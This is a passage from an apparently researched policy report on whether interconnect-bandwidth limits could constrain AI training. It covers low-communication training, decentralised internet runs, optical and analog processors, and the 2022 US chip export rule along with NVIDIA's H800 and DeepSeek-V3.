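SparseLoCo cut traffic almost 900-fold while raising the loss by only 0.01. It reached a lower loss than DiLoCo while sending far less data. Sarfi and colleagues think this is because the stored remainder serves the same purpose as the outer optimiser's momentum. Without momentum, DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.76 to 2.87. The last row shows a limit, since sending a quarter as many entries raised the loss by another 0.09. The model is very small by current standards, and the researchers were testing their own method.

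### Why more workers and longer separation cost quality

Workers that train separately move towards different solutions, so an average of their changes may suit none of them. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this as a drawback of DiLoCo, whose communication savings "come at the cost of aggregation quality".

The price rises with the number of workers. Charles and colleagues fitted one formula to all their DiLoCo results, for N parameters and M workers:

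loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116).

To keep the loss constant as the number of workers, M, grows, the number of parameters, N, must grow with the 0.118th power of M. The training runs used 20 tokens per parameter, so computing grows with the square of N, or about the 0.24th power of M. Each doubling of the number of workers therefore requires about 18% more computing, and 128 workers would need about three times as much as one. Epoch AI drew slightly lower figures from the same research, estimating that eight workers need 1.5 times as much computing as one and, by extrapolation, that 10,000 need 6 times as much.

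These estimates suggest that the size of the permitted group matters a great deal. If a rule slowed traffic only between buildings, a developer with four buildings would need about 40% more computing by this formula, or only about 6% more going by the result at 10 billion parameters. If it slowed traffic between groups of 128 accelerators, a developer with 100,000 accelerators would have almost 800 groups and would need nearly five times as much computing by the same formula, which would be a handicap but not a ban. That last figure extrapolates far beyond the study, which stopped at eight workers, and the formula ignores the finding that the penalty shrinks as models grow. An older result suggests the penalty could be larger. In the 2023 experiments by Douillard and colleagues, going from 8 workers to 64 used eight times as much computing but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

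The effect of longer separation is less predictable. In the same 2023 experiments, communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a much larger rise for eight workers on slow internet links. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps between communications raised the share of time spent computing from 36% to 85% at 100 Mb/s, but it also raised perplexity from 18.65 to 28.17. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to tell what caused the gap. Charles and colleagues found that long separation harms larger models less, which would favour frontier developers if this continues to hold.

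Memory is another constraint, because each worker must normally hold the whole model and the records its optimisers keep. Ordinary training with AdamW stores three numbers per parameter, and DiLoCo stores five. At four bytes each, DiLoCo's five numbers take 20 bytes per parameter, or 8.1 TB for Llama 3.1 405B. Streaming DiLoCo can leave most of the additional data in the host computer's cheaper memory, so for a model of 100 billion parameters the accelerators need only 2% more memory than usual. DeMo originally required the whole model to fit in each accelerator's memory, according to *DeToNATION* (2025), which proposes a version that divides the model among a server's accelerators.

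This rules out home computers as workers for large models, but not small groups of data-centre hardware. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 20.7 TB of memory, almost twice the 10.8 TB that Patel and Nishball give for a model of GPT-4's size. A limit would prevent each group from holding such a model only if it capped groups at a size much smaller than a rack.

Even then, developers could split the model between workers, with each worker holding some of its layers. The workers would have to exchange activations, which takes less bandwidth relative to computing for large models. Epoch AI reports that the company Pluralis Research has trained a model of 8 billion parameters this way, by restricting the activations to a form up to 100 times smaller. Nobody has shown that this works for models near the frontier.

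### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large cloud companies using these methods to combine their own data centres and communities using them to pool hardware over the internet. Internet projects lack the companies' computing power and fast private links, so they are a severe test of how little communication is enough for training. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, by ordinary data parallelism over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

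In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers of eight H100s each. It used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit updates. The servers trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates. In 2025 Nous Research used DeMo to train Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters.

Covenant-72B followed in March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe it as the largest run of its kind, with 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs could join, and up to 20 participants contributed to each round. A validator program ran quick checks on every participant, tested whether a sample of the updates improved the model, and used the resulting scores and rankings to choose which updates to accept. Participants used SparseLoCo with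 30 inner steps. They alternated 20 minutes of training with 70 seconds of communication, so they spent 94.5% of their time computing.

To compress its update, each participant divides it into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each number takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position. That makes 896 bits per block instead of 131,072 at 32-bit precision, a 146-fold reduction. Participants exchange updates only every 30 steps, so the total reduction is almost 4,400-fold compared with 32-bit data parallelism. The same settings would cut the outgoing traffic of each copy of Llama 3.1 405B from 131 GB/s to about 0.06 GB/s.

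Lidin and colleagues report that participants' connections ran at 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads, which seems too low. Each participant's update is about 2 GB by the arithmetic above, so uploading it would take 143 seconds, and downloading 19 others would take ten minutes. The reported 70 seconds would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make the connections eight times as fast as stated. Anyone using this run to set a legal limit would first need to establish which unit is correct.

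The finished model was about as good as older models of similar size trained on conventional clusters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, scored 65.6% after training on almost twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. The models had different training data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of low communication. Finishing a run over the internet also doesn't guarantee a useful model, since Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU in the same comparison, no better than guessing among four answers.

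All these runs are much smaller than frontier training runs. The computing figures below for Consilience, Covenant-72B and Marin are based on six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters each token uses.

| Run | Type | Computing (operations) | Relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 1/8,000 |
| Consilience (2025) | Internet | 3 × 10²³ | 1/1,700 |
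| Covenant-72B (2026) | Internet | 5 × 10²³ | 1/1,000 |
| Marin 535B (2026) | Open academic project | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1/200 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Frontier | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

Comparing Covenant-72B with Grok 4 understates its distance from the frontier, because Grok 4 came out the year before. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training has recently grown about fivefold a year, so the gap to the frontier runs of March 2026 was probably wider than a thousandfold. Even Marin, which runs on computing donated by a charitable foundation (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026), is about five times as large as Covenant-72B.

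Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the computing used in training runs over the internet had grown twentyfold a year since 2020. If that growth and growth at the frontier both continued at the same rates, internet runs would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years. Recent growth has been slower, though two runs are too few to establish a new trend. Computing rose about eightfold in the roughly 15 months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, compared with about fortyfold at the earlier rate.

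A lack of hardware, rather than bandwidth, probably holds these projects back. Epoch AI calculates that stronger compression would have let INTELLECT-1's network train a model eight times as large, using 64 times the computing, and that overlapping communication with training could multiply the computing by another four. Together these give about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the amount used to train GPT-4. But the largest active network that Epoch AI found had about 1/300 of the throughput of a frontier data centre.

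Epoch AI estimated how far such networks could grow by looking at two earlier projects. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, peaked at a speed that would allow about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on an AI data centre could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI infers from these projects that internet runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold beyond those of 2025. The lower comparison may overstate the potential of internet training, since most of the volunteers' computers could not have held a large model. The upper one assumes that investors would find internet training as profitable as mining bitcoin.

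### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning computes gradients only in its last stage, which makes the model's higher-scoring attempts at a task more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, which takes more GPU time than computing the gradients because the model writes one token at a time and the GPU spends much of that time waiting for data from memory.

Machines that only generate attempts don't need to synchronize with one another. They receive a copy of the model and return text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 KB at four bytes per token, whereas a model of 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB at 16-bit precision. The only large transfer is therefore the model sent to the machines, and it is the same for all of them. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, these machines often use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so they can keep working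 while the next version is being sent. They also need less memory because they hold only the parameters, which take up 64 GB in this example, whereas a DiLoCo worker would need 640 GB for the same model.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 is the largest decentralised example that Epoch AI lists. It used more than 800 machines to improve an existing model of 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much computing as those that trained the model, partly because the developers discarded groups of attempts with equal scores, which give the model nothing to learn from. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional centralised setting, so the decentralised method remains less tested at that scale.

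This is a problem for limits meant to stop training but allow inference. Scher and Thiergart, for example, propose giving each group of 128 chips enough external bandwidth for inference text but not for gradients. Completed attempts are text, so they would fit within that limit, but updated copies of the model might not. Sending a trillion-parameter model once an hour at 16-bit precision takes an average of 4.4 Gb/s. A cap on incoming traffic could therefore force the generating machines to use older versions of the model, while a cap on outgoing traffic alone would hardly affect them.

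## Would optical or analog processors still need fast links between devices?

Low-communication training changes the software, and it already works on GPUs. Optical and analog processors change the hardware, which raises the separate question of whether the need for fast links comes from the training calculation or from digital electronics. Computer scientists have proved part of the answer for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training. The rest depends on the new processors, which are still small and have mostly run models trained on digital machines.

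### The least that processors must exchange

Multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) with n rows and n columns in the classical way takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² results is a sum of n products. *Tight Memory-Independent Parallel Matrix Multiplication Communication Lower Bounds* (Al Daas, Ballard and colleagues, 2022) reviews four decades of proofs about how much data this work must move. In 1981 Hong and Kung proved that a processor with a fast memory that holds M numbers must move at least about n³/√M numbers between that memory and a slower one that holds the rest, in whatever order it does the work. In 2004 Irony, Toledo and Tiskin extended the result to P processors that share the job, each with a memory of size M. They showed that at least one processor must exchange about n³/(P√M) numbers with the others, so quadrupling each processor's memory halves the minimum.

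Beyond a certain point, more memory stops reducing the communication needed. Irony, Toledo and Tiskin also found a minimum that doesn't depend on the memory size M, and Ballard, Demmel and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Scaling of Matrix Multiplication Algorithms and Memory-Independent Communication Lower Bounds*, proved it for memories of any size. In the proof, each multiplication is a point in a cube with n points along every edge, and three faces of the cube represent the two input matrices and the result. The numbers a processor must handle to do a set of multiplications are the shadows that the set casts on those faces. A theorem from 1949 states that the product of the three shadows' sizes is at least the square of the number of points in the set. A processor that does its share of n³/P multiplications must therefore handle at least 3n²/P^(2/3) numbers, and it has to exchange all those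 that it doesn't hold at the start or keep at the end. Al Daas and colleagues showed that the factor of 3 is exact, because a known algorithm achieves it.

Suppose eight processors multiply two 16,384-by-16,384 matrices, which match the width of Llama 3.1 405B, and each processor starts and ends with an eighth of the data. Each processor must exchange at least 101 million numbers. With 64 processors, each does an eighth as much arithmetic but must still exchange 38 million numbers, more than a third as many as before.

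The version for matrices of unequal shape applies directly to gradients. To get the gradient for one table of parameters, the computer multiplies two long matrices, one of activations and one of corrections, and sums over every token in the batch. Meta's batches had 16.8 million tokens, about a thousand times the width of a 16,384-wide table. For those proportions, and for up to about a thousand processors, the minimum for each processor is almost exactly the size of that table's gradient. Data parallelism, in which every copy of the model contributes its whole gradient, is therefore already as economical as this calculation allows. (Returning the updated parameters to every copy takes a second transfer of about the same size.)

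These formulas depend only on the size of the problem, the number of processors and their memory. The hardware's other physical properties are used later, to calculate how long the job takes. In the model that Al Daas and colleagues use, a message of w numbers takes α + βw seconds and each arithmetic operation takes γ seconds. Using light or analog circuits would change α, β and γ but not how many numbers must be sent. A new kind of processor could still matter if it had more or less memory per device, or if it used shorter numbers, since a chip that works to 8 bits sends half as many bytes as one that works to 16.

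Faster multiplication algorithms don't remove the minimum on communication either. Strassen's method, from 1969, multiplies n-by-n matrices in about n^2.81 steps instead of n³. In *Graph Expansion and Communication Costs of Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2011), Ballard, Demmel and colleagues proved that P processors using a Strassen-like method with exponent ω, each with memory for M numbers, must each exchange at least about (n/√M)^ω × M/P numbers. Setting ω to 3 gives the classical result. In a later paper, they put the minimum for Strassen's method with unlimited memory at about n²/P^(2/2.81). With 64 processors, that is only about a sixth below the classical figure, ignoring constant factors, while the arithmetic for 16,384-wide matrices falls more than sixfold. Processors using the faster method would therefore spend a larger share of their time communicating. The proofs assume that no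 processor computes the same intermediate result twice, and they don't cover every fast algorithm.

The theorems leave open some ways to train with less communication. A single device with enough memory and speed for the whole job would need no links to other processors. The classical results also assume that the inputs start out in a single copy, as *Communication Lower Bounds for Distributed-Memory Computations* (2013) makes explicit, but a developer with spare memory can store extra copies in advance. Most importantly, the theorems apply to computing an exact product, and nobody has proved that learning requires one. DiLoCo already trains models without computing the exact gradient of the whole batch at each step, and a new kind of processor might bring a learning rule that departs further from exact computation.

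### A core ten times faster

The rate at which copies of a model exchange gradients, F/(3b), depends on the speed of the devices but not on what they are made of. With Llama's batch settings, a copy of the model on 128 Rubin GPUs needs about 2 TB/s each way, or 15 GB/s per GPU. If the copy ran instead on 128 hypothetical optical devices that trained ten times as fast, each step would take a tenth of the time but exchange the same amount of gradient data. The copy would then need about 20 TB/s each way, or an average of 150 GB/s per device. That is three quarters of the 200 GB/s that a Rubin's scale-out link provides, before any allowance for bursts.

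A developer could instead buy a tenth as many devices and finish in the same time as before. If each copy still used 128 devices, there would be a tenth as many copies, each processing ten times as many tokens per step. Each copy would need the original 2 TB/s, and the cluster's total gradient traffic would fall tenfold. If the developer kept all the copies and gave each one a tenth as many devices, each copy would still need 2 TB/s, but each device would have to carry ten times as much of that traffic.

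In this formula, F is the speed of the whole training step, which may be far below the advertised speed of an optical core. If a GPU spends 10% of its time on work that the new core can't do, making the other 90% ten times faster speeds up the step only 5.3 times, and the need for bandwidth would rise by the same factor.

### How light and analog memory multiply

In the simplest photonic processors, the brightness of a beam of light represents an input number. The beam passes through a modulator, which lets through a set fraction of the light. That fraction represents a parameter, so the brightness of the light that emerges represents the product of the two numbers. A detector adds these products by collecting several beams at once and producing a current proportional to their total brightness. One pass of light through an array of modulators and detectors multiplies a whole matrix by a list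 of numbers.

Other designs use interference between beams, or use tiny rings that resonate at particular colours. Interference-based designs are easier to reprogram but take up more room, while rings are compact but sensitive to temperature (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026, *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*).

Light is much less convenient for the nonlinear functions that a neural network applies between multiplications. Most photonic processors therefore convert each result to an electrical signal and then to digital numbers, apply the function electronically, and convert the output back to light for the next layer. Zhou and Dong (2026) warn in *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence* that the delay and energy of these conversions can cancel the gains from optical multiplication. Larger arrays reduce the conversions needed per multiplication,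 because an n-by-n array does n² multiplications per pass while its number of converters grows only in proportion to n. However, large arrays are hard to build, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute in *SUANPAN* to complicated interactions between beams as well as to the conversions.

Some groups are trying to keep data in optical form throughout. Penn Engineering announced a chip in 2025 that computes nonlinear functions with light, and AAAS's *Introducing LightGen, a chip for ultra-fast, ultra-efficient generative AI* (2025) describes an all-optical chip for generative tasks. In the more common hybrid designs, results leave the processor as ordinary digital numbers, so they can travel over the same kinds of links as a GPU's results.

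Analog in-memory chips multiply by passing current through memory cells. *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* describes the usual layout, a grid of wires with a memory cell at every crossing. Each cell's conductance, or how easily current flows through it, represents a parameter. The chip represents each input as a voltage on a row. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in each column add up automatically.

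Analog in-memory computing is attractive because the parameters never move. A GPU keeps them in separate memory chips and must fetch them for every calculation. *Bio-inspired Learning and Decision-Making with Probabilistic In-Memory Computing Hardware* (2026) calls the connection to that memory a critical bottleneck and presents analog in-memory computing as the most complete way to avoid it. This reduces traffic inside a device, but the effect on traffic between devices depends on how many chips the model fills.

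### What the published processors have done

*Nature* published papers on two photonic processors in April 2025. One of them, Envise, from the American company Lightmatter, has four 128-by-128 arrays and performs 65.5 trillion operations per second on about 80 watts. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, it ran unmodified standard models for recognising images, processing text and playing Atari games. Precision is a weakness of analog processors, so Envise gives each block of numbers a shared scale and amplifies weak signals before converting them. Liu and colleagues report that an image-recognition network using this method kept 97.8% of its usual accuracy without retraining.

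Lightelligence, which also employs Liu and colleagues, developed the second processor, PACE. In *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency*, Hua, Divita and colleagues (2025) report that PACE combines more than 16,000 optical components and completes a cycle in as little as 3 nanoseconds. They demonstrated it on Ising problems, which involve finding the best combination of many yes-or-no choices, rather than on AI models. Lightelligence's *Company Profile* describes a newer card, PACE 2, which has a 128-by-128 matrix. The company says the card has run complex commercial models.

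In September 2025 Microsoft followed with a machine built from small lamps, a light modulator and analog electronics. In *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025) trained the machine's models on a digital simulation of the hardware and then transferred the finished parameters. In a test on handwritten digits, the machine chose the same label as the simulation for 99.8% of the images. In *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) also trained their models digitally. Their processor identified 98% of handwritten digits correctly but only 72% of a sample of small colour photographs.

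Analog memory chips have held far larger models. *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips* describes a speech transcription system with 45 million parameters spread over five chips.

| Processor | Parameters held at once | Precision | What it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter Envise | 65,536 | 16-bit format with shared scales | Image, text and game-playing models |
| Lightelligence PACE | 4,096 | 7.6 bits on average | Ising problems |
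| Microsoft's optical computer | 256 | 9 bits | Simple image recognition, curve fitting, optimisation |
| Meyer and colleagues' processor | 27 | 11% average error, with four readings averaged | Simple image recognition |
| Analog speech system (five chips) | 45 million | Close to software accuracy | Speech transcription |

None of these systems trained the models it ran. They are also too slow to replace GPUs. Matching one Rubin at rated speeds would take about 260 Envise processors, so a developer who switched today would need many more devices and links. A single 16,384-by-16,384 table would have to pass through a 128-by-128 array in 16,384 pieces, and another component would have to add up the partial results.

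A regulator would find the same kinds of port on these systems as on digital ones. Lightmatter mounted Envise on PCIe cards, the standard way to add a processor to a server, with up to eight cards and two ordinary processors in each machine. Meyer and colleagues controlled their system over Ethernet.

Researchers have trained models on optical and analog hardware only at a very small scale. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate for inference* describes a chip trained, with and without labels, to sort images of 112 by 112 pixels. In *Transfer Learning on Edge Using 14nm CMOS Compatible ReRAM Array*, IBM researchers trained an analog memory chip on compressed images of handwritten digits and only simulated the larger cases. IBM Research's *New algorithms open possibilities for training AI models on analog chips* reports that larger networks still perform worse when trained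 this way, and quotes a researcher on the team saying they don't know why.

Even running existing language models on analog hardware is difficult. A paper by IBM and ETH Zurich, summarised in Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs on Analog In-Memory Computing Based Hardware (IBM Research, ETH Zurich)*, found that unmodified models are less accurate on noisy analog hardware than they are with 4-bit digital numbers.

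### If the parameters stay in place

*Circuit and Architectural Challenges for Analog In-Memory Compute* (2024), an IBM tutorial, recommends chips that hold a language model's parameters permanently, so that only activations move in and out. Applied to training, this design could remove the gradient traffic. If a developer spreads one copy of the model over many analog chips and passes the whole batch through it, each chip receives the activations and corrections for its own parameters. The chip can then calculate and apply their gradient without sending it to other chips, because there are no other copies of the model to synchronize.

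The activations still have to travel between chips, and small chips increase this traffic. The developer would replace gradient traffic between pods with activation traffic among tens of thousands of chips. The five speech chips held about 9 million parameters each, so Llama 3.1 405B would fill 45,000 of them, and a single 16,384-by-16,384 table of parameters would cover about 30. Each chip would hold a block of roughly 3,000 by 3,000 parameters. For every token, it would receive 3,000 activations and send out 3,000 partial sums, and the backward pass would double this. To match the 2.7 million tokens per second of Meta's cluster, each chip would need about 16 GB/s each way, even at one byte per number. That is several times the 1 to 3 GB/s that each of Meta's GPUs needed for gradients, though less than the 38 GB/s for tensor parallelism.

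Some of the numbers in a language model can't stay in place. When the model relates tokens to one another, it multiplies numbers it has just computed from the text. In *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025) propose using a separate type of analog memory for this step because a chip can rewrite it efficiently.

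Training also changes every parameter at every step, which neither optical nor analog hardware does well. Meyer and colleagues need 62 milliseconds to reload their 27 parameters, mostly because their control electronics are slow, and they keep the parameters fixed over long runs of inputs. Liu and colleagues report that optical memories made from phase-change materials have problems including slow switching and limited endurance. Designs that fix their parameters more completely are less usable for training. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes permanently building a finished model into an analog device, which could run that model but never train another, so the developer would still have to train the model elsewhere first.

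Using each parameter several times per token also reduces traffic. Microsoft's optical computer sends its results back through the same matrix until they stop changing, which took about nine passes in its image and curve-fitting tests. If training a model of this type took nine times as much arithmetic per parameter, each step would last nine times as long but the gradient would stay the same size, so the rate of gradient exchange would fall to a ninth of F/(3b). Digital processors can run such models too, so this saving comes from the choice of model, although the optical machine needs far fewer resources for the extra passes.

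### Learning rules without a shared gradient

The usual way of calculating gradients relies on an exact mathematical description of the model, and physical hardware rarely matches that description. Zhou and Dong point out that manufacturing errors make a chip behave differently from the simulation used to train it. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that let the hardware learn directly.

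Local rules give each layer its own goal, so it can adjust its parameters without waiting for corrections from later layers. In the forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022 partly with analog hardware in mind, each layer learns to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. No corrections pass backward, so about half of the traffic between pipeline stages disappears. But each layer still produces an adjustment for every one of its parameters, so copies of the model must exchange as much data as they would with an ordinary gradient. A local rule alone would therefore leave F/(3b) roughly unchanged, unless it also changed the amount of arithmetic.

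Perturbation methods are a more serious challenge to an interconnect limit. The hardware makes small random changes to its parameters, measures whether the result improves, and keeps or reverses each change. *Model-free optical processors using in situ reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization* uses a related approach, in which an optical processor learns from measured results instead of a simulation. If many copies of a model generate their random changes from a shared list of seeds, each copy can reconstruct the others' changes and needs to receive only a single score for each trial. The copies would then exchange a few bytes per trial instead of hundreds of gigabytes, which no practical bandwidth limit would prevent.

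This method can take a very large number of trials, because each one shows only whether a single random direction was good or bad, and a model with N parameters has N independent directions. In the worst case, matching the information in one ordinary gradient takes on the order of N trials. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be hundreds of billions of passes through the model instead of one forward and one backward pass. A processor a thousand times faster than a GPU would not nearly make up the difference. The worst case may be too pessimistic, because some directions matter much more than others, but the optical experiments are far too small to show how much this would help a large language model.

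Differences between individual analog chips could also make it harder to combine their work. If a chip's parameters compensate for its own defects, an adjustment learned on it may not suit another. Meyer and colleagues avoid this by training with generic random noise instead of one device's measured errors, so the same parameters can run on different chips. They train on digital hardware.

### If a few devices are enough

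An interconnect limit would have little effect if a few optical or analog devices could do the work of a whole cluster. Kalinin and colleagues estimate that a future version of Microsoft's optical computer with 25 optical modules could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 800 watts. Sixteen such machines would roughly match the speed that Meta's 16,384 GPUs achieved in training Llama, but only if they could run at full speed and train models at all.

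The difficulty is memory, because each of these machines would hold only 100 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B would need about 4,000 of them, or 100,000 modules. The modules would also have to be closely connected. A square matrix of 100 million parameters produces 10,000 results per pass. At 2 billion passes per second and one byte per result, that is equivalent to 20 TB/s, twice the rate of the link between the two dies of a Blackwell Ultra. Microsoft's design keeps these results inside the machine as analog signals and outputs only the settled answer.

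A machine too small to hold all of a model's parameters at once could load them in batches. Kalinin and colleagues ran a model of 4,096 parameters on hardware built for 256 by processing 16 blocks one after another, which took 16 times as long. A large model would need a big external memory and a very fast connection to it, which is the bottleneck these designs were meant to avoid.

Denser analog memory might be a better way to build a small cluster. *Physical Foundation Models* puts the largest programmable analog chips at under 100 million parameters. But *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026), a project that IBM and Micron supported, offers 4.8 million parameters per square millimetre using the stacked flash memory found in solid-state drives. At that density, Llama 3.1 405B would fit on about 84,000 square millimetres of silicon, or roughly a hundred of the largest dies that chip factories normally make.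 Each die could hold more than a whole layer, so neighbouring dies would exchange only activations, at about 88 GB/s each way if they matched the speed of Meta's cluster. All hundred dies might fit in one rack, where a limit on traffic between pods would not affect them.

For training, this is still speculative. The density figure covers only the memory and its computing circuits, each die would have to work several times as fast as a Rubin, and flash memory is slow to rewrite and wears out if rewritten often. It could suit inference much sooner. If someone solved these problems, a rule would have to limit what happens inside the rack or count computing power directly.

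Companies that build photonic processors seem to expect links between devices to remain important for now. Lightmatter writes that today's problem is connecting millions of chips, and that moving data would still limit systems even if computing used almost no energy. Lightelligence also sells optical links for GPU clusters. Both companies profit from demand for faster links, so they are not impartial, but they would also gain much from a processor that made those links unnecessary.

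## What happened when the United States put a link-speed limit in its 2022 chip rule?

A US limit on link speed for ordinary digital chips took effect in October 2022, as part of export controls meant to slow China's military use of AI. The government replaced it thirteen months later. While the limit was in force, NVIDIA sold Chinese customers versions of its best chips with slower links, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later used some of them to train one of the strongest models of 2024.

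### The 2022 criterion

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the limit in an entry called 3A090. (The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.) Exporters needed a licence to send a chip covered by this entry to China, and officials would normally refuse one. The entry covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

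- Its "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" was at least 600 GB/s.
- It scored at least 4,800 for processing, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A chip reached this score with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

The first condition added up the traffic in both directions over all of a chip's connections except those to volatile memory, the working memory that is erased when the power goes off. A chip at the threshold could therefore send about 300 GB/s and receive the same. The condition also covered chips "programmable to have" that rate, so a manufacturer could not comply by limiting the rate in software if the buyer could undo the limit.

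This entry applied to more than digital electronics. Its list of computing units included photonics, analog multipliers and analog memory. It counted analog operations as if they used 8-bit numbers, so Lightmatter's Envise would score about 520, a ninth of the threshold. The link condition didn't mention any physical medium. But a chip had to meet both conditions, so a device that did a whole cluster's work internally and exchanged little data with other devices would have been exempt, however fast it was.

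A weaker entry, 3A991.p, covered any chip with a transfer rate of at least 150 GB/s or a speed of at least 8 trillion operations per second, so a fast link was enough by itself. But the entry required licences only for countries under anti-terrorism controls, such as Iran and North Korea, not for China.

Officials seem to have chosen link speed mainly to keep the rule narrow. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, said the government wanted to affect commerce as little as possible, and described the controlled chips as both very fast and able to send information to other chips very rapidly. Chips with both properties are well suited to supercomputers and AI clusters. The 2022 entry did not cover NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card, because its links are too slow. The card scores about 5,300 for processing, which is above the threshold, but it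 has no NVLink and its connection to the rest of the computer carries only 64 GB/s.

The thresholds also closely matched NVIDIA's A100, then the company's main data-centre GPU, which scores 4,992 for processing and has 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. A few weeks before the rule, NVIDIA and AMD had announced that they needed licences to sell the A100 and several other chips to China.

### The A800 and H800

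A company that wanted to keep selling to China could reduce either a chip's processing speed or its link speed. About a month after the rule, NVIDIA announced the A800, an A100 with the same processing speed but with NVLink bandwidth cut from 600 GB/s to 400.

The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100. Press reports give different figures for its link speed, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that trained on these chips, reports that NVIDIA cut it from 900 to 400 GB/s. Both figures count the two directions together, so an H800 could send 200 GB/s over NVLink. The chip's other main connection, to the network adapter and host computer, adds 128 GB/s, for a total of 528 GB/s. NVIDIA also slowed the chip's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but not for training AI models.

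The H800 was as fast as an H100 at AI arithmetic. Its processing score was about 15,800, more than three times both the threshold and the A100's score. The rule therefore stopped sales of the A100 but allowed sales of a much faster chip whose links were a third slower.

### DeepSeek's use of the H800

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s. The main training run took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on that cluster, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $5.6 million. According to the report, the model performs comparably to GPT-4o and other leading closed models.

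Several of DeepSeek's design choices reduced the traffic between chips or overlapped it with computation. The clearest response to slower NVLink was to avoid tensor parallelism, which needs the fastest links. DeepSeek could do this because it saved enough memory in other ways.

Llama 3.1 405B, which did use tensor parallelism, gives a rough idea of how much the H800 would have slowed a developer who kept the method. Each of Meta's GPUs exchanged 237 GB of partial results per training step. At the full rated speed, this takes a little over half a second on an H100 and would take 1.2 seconds on an H800. If the GPUs had to wait for the whole exchange, the slower links would make a 6.2-second step about a tenth longer. A buyer could roughly make up the difference with a tenth more chips, so even without new software the limit would have raised the cost of training only modestly.

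DeepSeek also had to handle traffic between experts on different servers. Each server had eight 400 Gb/s InfiniBand adapters, one per GPU, the same speed Meta provided for its H100s. The export rule did not restrict this scale-out network, because each adapter uses only 100 GB/s of a chip's total two-way bandwidth. DeepSeek's model sends each token to eight of 256 specialised experts in a layer, but restricts those eight to at most four servers. The sending GPU transmits one copy of the token to each of those servers over InfiniBand, and NVLink then passes it to the right GPUs inside.

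To hide the remaining traffic, DeepSeek wrote a pipeline schedule called DualPipe. It feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends, so that each GPU can compute on one micro-batch while sending and receiving data for another. The technical report describes the result as "near-full computation-communication overlap". To manage the communication, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU, about 15%, which left fewer for computation.

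Zhao and colleagues put the training work at about 250 billion operations per token. To process 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million GPU-hours, each of DeepSeek's H800s must have averaged about 390 trillion operations per second, almost as many as the 400 trillion that Meta got from each H100. But DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers Meta used, so an H100 cluster running DeepSeek's software might have been noticeably faster. A model with so many small experts may also be harder to run efficiently on any chip.

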